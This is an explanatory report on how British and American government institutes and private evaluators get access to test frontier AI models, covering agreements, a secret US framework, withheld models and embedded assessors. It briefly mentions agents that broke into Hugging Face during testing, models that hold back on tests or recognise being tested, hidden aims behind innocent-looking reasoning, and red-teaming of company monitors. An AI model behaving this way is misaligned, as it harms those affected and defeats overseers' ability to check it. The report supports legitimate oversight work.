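By November staff had received a request to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Raman formally leads the centre, but Kratsios and Cairncross appear to direct at least part of its work. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan experts in charge. A researcher considering a job there would have to weigh both views without knowing who the next director will be.

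### Judging a former employer

The experience that qualified Burns for the job was also the reason he lost it. The people who know best how to get the most out of frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, so a government that hires these people is often hiring staff with ties to those companies.

Shares in AI companies are the most obvious problem. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic before he became chair of the British taskforce, and he sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a £1,000 investment would have grown to as much as £225,000, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right. Selling removes the financial interest completely,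 but few people can be expected to give up so much, and a company's former employees may hold much of their wealth in shares that they cannot easily sell.

Some critics point to more indirect ties. The Washington Examiner pointed out that Buchanan's research centre at Georgetown drew almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and a major early investor in Anthropic. This is a weaker case than Hogarth's, because Buchanan was a White House adviser, not a tester, and the government repaid Georgetown for his salary every month. The same reasoning would also implicate a large share of the academics who study AI safety, because Open Philanthropy has funded so much of the field.

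Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police than those over shares, which staff can sell, as Hogarth did. Someone on a tour of duty at AISI may want to work for OpenAI or Google afterwards, and might soften a finding to stay on good terms with them. Testers can also have an incentive to find flaws, since breaking a company's safeguards demonstrates a security researcher's skill to future employers.

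Testing bodies can find good people outside the AI companies, although the usual defence of hiring from companies is that no other pool of such expertise exists. Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, Summerfield has an academic background and Davies came from university. Former company staff are hardest to replace where the work depends on knowing how companies train their models. According to the Times, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, though AISI itself describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Someone who has trained such a model can fill part of that gap from experience, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement.

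Both countries deal with these ties mainly through general rules for officials. AISI's staff come under the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to use their position, or information gained from it, for private benefit. In the United States, it is a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. An ethics rule also generally keeps them off matters involving anyone who employed them in the past year, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can waive the ethics rule when it needs the official's help.

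Under the American rules, Burns could have sold any Anthropic shares and stood aside from work on its models for a year. Without a waiver, the director of the main civilian testing body would then have had no part in judging Mythos, which Anthropic had just announced and whose hacking ability was worrying governments that spring. That restriction would have ended after a year, but Burns could do nothing about the reported objection to him, which was that he had worked for a company in a dispute with the president's administration.

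Staff size also affects how well such rules work. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it can probably test an Anthropic model without using former Anthropic employees. CAISI has a few dozen people spread over cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and foreign models, and may have only one or two who know a particular kind of test well. If one of them used to work for the model's developer, CAISI has to choose between granting a waiver and running a weaker evaluation.

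## Testing agreements, and what happened when models were withheld

An institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with CAISI, and the British government has memoranda with the first three. A company can leave any of these arrangements without legal penalty. At first the main risk was that a company would share a model late or not at all. Since June 2026 the White House has also influenced who gets access to new American models, and in September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold theirs from AISI.

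### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do but is not normally legally binding. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST summarised the terms in a press release but did not publish the memoranda.

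Both agreements remained in place after the administration that signed them left office. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those instructions went beyond testing, so the new texts may differ on what CAISI does with its results. They kept the central exchange of the 2024 agreements, early access in return for expert testing.

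On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that might require government clearance of new models before release. Companies that feared such a rule had a reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

Under the terms the Commerce Department announced, CAISI may evaluate a model both before and after its release. Testing after release is useful because developers keep changing a model's safeguards and tools, so earlier results can go out of date. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards for testing. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* that the tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

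The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester may have to compare its answers with secret information, which cannot go on an ordinary computer. CAISI's own mission covers unclassified evaluations, so it needs other agencies for this work. Evaluators from those agencies can take part and give feedback through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency taskforce that CAISI convenes. The centre created it in November 2024, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments.

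MeriTalk reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Companies were therefore handing over models in practice. The total does not show how many evaluations took place before a launch or how early they began.

Much else about the agreements is private, including how many days CAISI gets with a model, which models count as major, and who decides whether it may publish a result. The announcement of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The agreements probably had not ended, because Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was still trying to recruit another company, Meta, in late June.

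Meta was the most prominent American developer outside the scheme, and it is unclear whether it has since signed with CAISI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Meta attended a White House meeting in August where the companies present agreed to a separate voluntary framework for reviewing models. Different officials run that framework, so agreeing to it does not amount to signing a CAISI testing agreement.

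### What Britain has in writing

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. AISI's access began with this understanding, which did not commit any company to a particular model or date. The two governments and the companies have since signed more formal documents.

| Date | Parties | What they announced about models |
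|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | British and American governments | The two institutes would develop tests together, share information and run at least one joint test |
| August 2024 | CAISI with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release |
| February 2025 | British government with Anthropic | Cooperation with AISI on research into capabilities and security risks |
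| July 2025 | British government with OpenAI | Exchange of technical information with AISI |
| December 2025 | British government and AISI with Google DeepMind | Joint safety research, with shared access to models, data and ideas |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluations before and after release, including in classified settings |

The British government has published its memoranda with the three developers, but they contain little about testing and deal largely with other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. They do not give AISI a fixed number of days with each new model, and the OpenAI memorandum is explicitly not legally binding. In September 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had separate formal agreements with both institutes and had given them early access to a research version of its o1 model. Those agreements probably come closer to the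 practical terms of testing, but they are not public.

The arrangement between the two governments produced results before CAISI had any agreements of its own. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024, and AISI passed its findings to the American institute. Later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model, and then o1, before release. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which promised closer work between the institutes and staff exchanges. The US reportedly suspended the wider deal that December in a trade dispute.

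The public documents do not specify what one institute may tell the other about an unreleased model. A company may have promised access to one institute under confidentiality rules that do not cover the other. Sharing information can reduce duplicated work when both institutes have the model, but it is a poor substitute for access when only one does, because the excluded institute cannot check how the other ran its tests or run tests that the other left out.

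### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, began a second American scheme for examining unreleased models. The scheme concentrates on hacking ability, and CAISI does not run it. Under the White House's text of the order, the three lead agencies (the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) need only consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. A draft from May left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

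The order gave the agencies 60 days to set up a secret benchmark and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA uses the benchmark to classify models, and any model above its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

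Under the order, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Press reports usually describe this access as lasting up to 30 days before release, but if partners then have the model for two weeks before the public launch, the government's access could start 44 days before that launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three and still meet the order's wording. BGR found that some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days.

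The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or government clearance for new models. But in June, while officials were still writing the framework, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its next model, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

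The government went further with Anthropic that month, imposing temporary export restrictions on two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. By the middle of July, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. These measures were separate from the voluntary framework, but they must have affected how companies saw it. A developer that considered refusing a government request in August knew that the government had just used export controls against a competitor.

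The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies the next day. Rozen (2026) wrote in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials did not disclose how they would report test results or which metrics they would use.

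Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were in those meetings or had heard about them. According to Nolan, it covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were almost ready to launch, not early versions. Testers can then examine a model close to the final product, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

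During the review, the government is to keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail. The framework would also limit employees' access, which Nolan takes to mean that a company's own staff might have to restrict their use of the model while the government examines it. If she is right, the framework would address a risk that tests before public release can miss, because companies often use new models internally for some time before selling them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and an unreleased model was partly responsible.

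The framework leaves out open-weight models, as several people familiar with the August meeting said in giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. Leaving out American ones is harder to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall published weights, which makes a review before release more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

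Nolan reported that a group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, seems to be the most active. It was one of two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and it later answered a legal demand for the framework's documents. CAISI's role is less clear. If its staff do report informally to the White House, the two American schemes may be less separate in practice than on paper.

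The administration has refused to publish the framework. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified", the government did not have to "broadcast them to everyone". Classifying the benchmark makes sense because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Neither concern applies to rules on confidentiality, the length of access or the choice of partners.

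Groups on both sides of the debate over regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook could not protect the public if only the companies knew its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will come to prefer models the government has reviewed, while they cannot find out whether their own models qualify.

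The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the documents, arguing that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who received the records from the group, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared that month.

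It remains unpublished. Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September over the release of records, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Late and missing models before 2026

AISI had trouble getting models long before the White House became involved. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were not yet sharing their models with the institute before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement, and Meta's Nick Clegg did not want developers to have to satisfy a different testing body in every country.

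The practical objections could be solved, at least by companies that wanted to solve them. Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet within two months of the Politico report, and OpenAI shared o1 that autumn. Clegg's objection, about the number of governments involved, has become more pressing since then. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like organisations in ten other countries, and a developer cannot easily give each of them several weeks with an unreleased model.

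The next dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 in a version it called experimental. Google published a short account of its safety tests only about three weeks later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about their safety testing, including whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking this promise. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter.

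Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. The reply did not establish whether AISI had received the model before 25 March, as pre-deployment access would require. The "experimental" label on the first version makes little difference, because outside users could already work with it.

Neither episode proves that a company withheld a model to avoid scrutiny. In 2024 the institute was new and had not yet shown developers how it would protect their models. Google may have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it could complete its paperwork. Because the agreements set no public deadlines, outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or disagreed about what it had promised.

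### The September request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to secure software. About ten days later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

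The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Given the gaps in 2024, that can be true only of the period after early testing became routine, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro makes even that uncertain. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes a narrower claim, that AISI had not previously been left out of early tests of Anthropic's models. This is easier to accept if it refers to the period since mid-2024.

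The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with the company and had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. At that stage, withholding Mythos 5.1 could have been one company's decision. The Next Web suggested that if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before launch, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception.

Anthropic released its next model on 22 September, and AISI reportedly did not get that one either. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the following day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

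| Model | Launch | AISI's access before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | No; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none; OpenAI did not confirm it |

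The evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit in a month. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. OpenAI declined to comment, and the reports of the request do not show whether it had planned to give AISI the two smaller GPT-6 models.

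A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The security argument is reasonable for a model such as Mythos 5.1, which can find and exploit flaws in software. Whoever tests it first may learn of weaknesses in American systems before their owners fix them. But Britain is a close intelligence ally, and its testers would be more likely to report such flaws than to exploit them.

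The argument is weaker for models that were about to go on sale. British testers could use Opus 5.5 once it was available to customers, so withholding it from AISI until then protected American systems only for a short time. But AISI lost the period in which its findings could have changed the product. If American reviewers take the full 30 days and the company launches as soon as they finish, a British institute that has to wait for them has no time to test before the launch. The two institutes could instead test at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024.

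The official also said that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict this, because American testers may have finished with that model before AISI received it. The policy fits the June order, which gives the US government access before other trusted partners, but the order leaves open whether AISI is a trusted partner. In August the British government did not respond when reporters asked whether foreign governments would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

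Anthropic and OpenAI could legally have refused the White House's request, since the order creates no duty to obey. Refusing would have been especially risky for Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already declared it a supply-chain risk and the government had restricted its exports in June. AISI could offer expert testing and a good working relationship, but it had no comparable way to pressure either company.

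Commentators disagreed about whether Britain or AI safety had lost more. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had already called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. On that view, the United States also lost out, because the better-funded institute might have found problems that CAISI missed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought the episode was only the beginning. He argued that a British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Others concluded that testing should be compulsory, though a British law would have been hard to apply to a model that an American company was offering only to American organisations.

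### The reversal, and access since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately for the change. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the institute would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier reports of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have received the same request, or the new permission may cover every major American developer that works with AISI.

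Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer, because AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. Butcher wrote that a White House instruction in September prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so either the instruction came earlier than he suggests or Anthropic acted before receiving one.

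Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters interpreted the change as a softer American position on international AI safety efforts. Some other evidence supports this, as Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But the narrower explanation that one ally appealed successfully fits the known facts equally well. The administration had not announced any general right for foreign institutes to test American models.

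The EU's experience also suggests that access depends on individual negotiations. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still did not have Mythos 5.1. Britain's longer relationship with the companies had given AISI earlier access to more models, but for a few weeks it was waiting for Mythos 5.1 too.

The reports of the reversal do not name any model that AISI received as a result, or specify how long before launch companies would now share new ones. The Telegraph's account shows that developers can cooperate with AISI without displeasing the White House, but each company still decides whether to do so. On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated access as restored but thought AISI could no longer take it for granted. The framework is supposed to list the trusted partners who get early access to covered models. If AISI is on that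 list, Britain is in a more secure position than in September, but the administration will not release the text containing the list.

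## What the testers are given

When AISI regains access to a model, how much it can find out depends on the kind of access it gets. A company can give testers a login to a product that refuses dangerous questions, or let them work in its offices with access to the training records, and most arrangements fall somewhere between. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They argue that with fuller access, testers miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to exaggerate one, because they can rerun a surprising test and check how the company had set the model up.

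### Reaching the model

Most outside testers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts to a model on the company's computers and receive the answers. If the model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent, the testers have shown that it can help make one, but if it refuses, they have learned little about its ability. Testers who have to wait for the public release are worse off. The product's safeguards hide the upper limit of the model's ability, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and usage caps may leave too few answers for a sound result.

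Companies can give testers a version with reduced safeguards by supplying a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, or by switching off the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. A low score from such a version is much better evidence that the model lacks an ability than a low score from the ordinary version. Testers still need the ordinary version to find out how easily the safeguards fail.

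Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary of it. Testers who can read the raw text, called the chain of thought, get some evidence of whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. These two cases can look the same from the answers alone. But the chain of thought is not a full record of what the model computes, so a model could have a hidden aim even if its reasoning looks innocent.

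Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester picks. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can find out how easily an attacker could train away its refusals, which matters most if the company sells fine-tuning or plans to publish the weights (the model's parameters). They can also train the model on a few solved problems and test it on new ones. If its score rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already and the earlier prompts had failed to bring it out. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. It reported in October 2026 that the filtering worked but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

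The deepest access is to the model's internals. Some testers get the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. If a model picks the right option on an exam question 30% of the time, a tester who sees only the answers has to ask many times to estimate that figure, while one who sees the probabilities can read it directly. With full access, testers can also examine activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, and may find signs that the model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Testers who hold the weights can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw the version behind an API at any time.

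Charnock and colleagues think that prompts and answers may be enough for testing a minor model update. They suggest some access to the model's internals for a release with a significant jump in ability, and full access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the test result. Claude Mythos would probably have qualified for full access.

### Knowing how the company built and tested it

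A tester who has the model but no background information can measure what it does but cannot explain the score. A high score on hacking puzzles means less if the training data included the puzzles, and usually only the developer can check that. AISI's researchers reportedly do not get such details about the top models.

A developer's own data can help outside testers find weaknesses in its safety claims. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It shared non-public material with METR, a private nonprofit that tests frontier models, for a review of the report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to be good evidence about the overall risk.

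METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because its own tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields. With only the documents, METR would probably have rejected a conclusion it thought was right, but it needed them to see that Anthropic's argument was weak.

### Queries and days

The number of queries matters because some failures are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it. With 300 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. Testers also need a large allowance to let a model work on a hard task for a long time. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising computing limits changed how capable models appeared.

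In a few days, testers can run existing tests and read some of the output. With several weeks, they can also fix faulty tests, follow up odd results and design new tests for the model. Charnock and colleagues describe testing periods ranging from no time before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private laboratory that studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

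The longest review under Trump's June 2026 order is 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is at the top of that range. But extra days would not help if the order's secret benchmark measured the wrong thing. It measures only hacking ability, and the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. As *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues, this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

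### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The institutes disclose little about the terms of each test. AISI's publication list names many of the models the institute has examined but does not give test durations. A dash in the table marks a detail found in neither that list nor the paper by Charnock and colleagues.

| Model | Institute | Form of access | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI | — | Less than a week |
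| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI | Pre-release snapshot | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | AISI | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | AISI | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI | Access before release | — |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | AISI | None before launch | None before launch |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | AISI and CAISI | Published weights | No limit set by the developer |
| Unreleased American models, unnamed | CAISI | Often with reduced safeguards | — |

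The only firm duration for a closed model is more than a year old, and AISI may get longer now. The missing details make the institutes' results harder to interpret. If AISI reports that it could not break a model's safeguards, a reader needs to know whether it tried for two days or two months. The open-weight models in the table are the only ones for which outsiders can be sure the developer did not restrict the test.

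### Risks before the launch

Even a month of testing with every tool is late if it starts when the product is almost ready, because the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. No test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model. Testers cannot examine those procedures through an API. Apollo is also concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

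AISI has come to a similar view about timing. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This judgement is notable because Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI's work as centred on getting models before companies release them.

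AISI set out the practices and controls it considers most urgent and offered to develop them with companies and other governments. It hopes they will later inform formal technical standards but is not trying to make them compulsory. It can therefore start testing earlier only if companies let it. Some already have, at least in part. AISI's Control Red Team has attacked the monitors companies use on their own AI systems and published early lessons in July 2026.

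The American response is also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. One of the ten practices is to notify the government, which informs officials after an incident but gives testers no earlier access to the model. The White House's framework also starts late, with models that are reportedly almost ready to launch.

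Testing can happen before a product launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot tied to a date, which a company could not avoid by delaying a product. For one month from 16 February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally, including raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, suggests another possible trigger for testing. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. An outside tester could check the documentation at each stage.

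Models keep changing during development, so a result from March may no longer hold for the version that customers get in June, and someone still has to test the final version. Earlier access would therefore add to the institutes' work, which would be harder for CAISI, with a few dozen people, than for AISI.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now work inside the AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material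 to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

After these two visits, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive it. Syzov (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but METR, unlike those examiners, has no legal power.

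OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Their terms differ a good deal, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with what the two governments get. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one moment in its training.

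| Tester | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, offices and conversations with staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
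| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models with raw reasoning, including at least one for internal use only | Nothing about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |
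| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |
| AISI | Less than a week in one case | Models before release, and some companies' monitors | Publishes many results, but the companies' rights are unclear |
| CAISI | — | Models before release, often with reduced safeguards | The administration reportedly stopped publication in June 2026 |

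OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The nonprofit Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

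Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee privately describes a failed safety test, for example, OpenAI can decline to confirm the account, but Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these disclosure rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. If AISI and CAISI negotiated the same rights, they could fill in many of the dashes in the table of cases without revealing anything about the models.

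Anthropic's redactions show how much these rights matter. The categories it may redact include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

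Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached that view using a private version of the report and other nonpublic data.

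Earlier reviews lost less to redaction. METR (2025) judged that the redactions to an Anthropic report were justified on balance. In the four-company pilot of early 2026, METR found that redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. The comparison is rough because the reviews covered different subjects, but evaluators who see more secrets probably have more that they cannot publish.

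As far as the public record shows, METR's staff at Anthropic see more of a developer's daily work than any government tester does. Companies may find it easier to open up to a nonprofit, because a contract can specify what the nonprofit may disclose. A government can share what it learns with other agencies, and in both countries people can request official documents, as Protect Democracy did with the White House framework. The law protects trade secrets from such requests, so the risk of disclosure can explain only part of the difference in access. The institutes can combine test results with national security expertise that private evaluators may lack, an advantage the AI Security Institute cited in 2024 as a reason for state testing.

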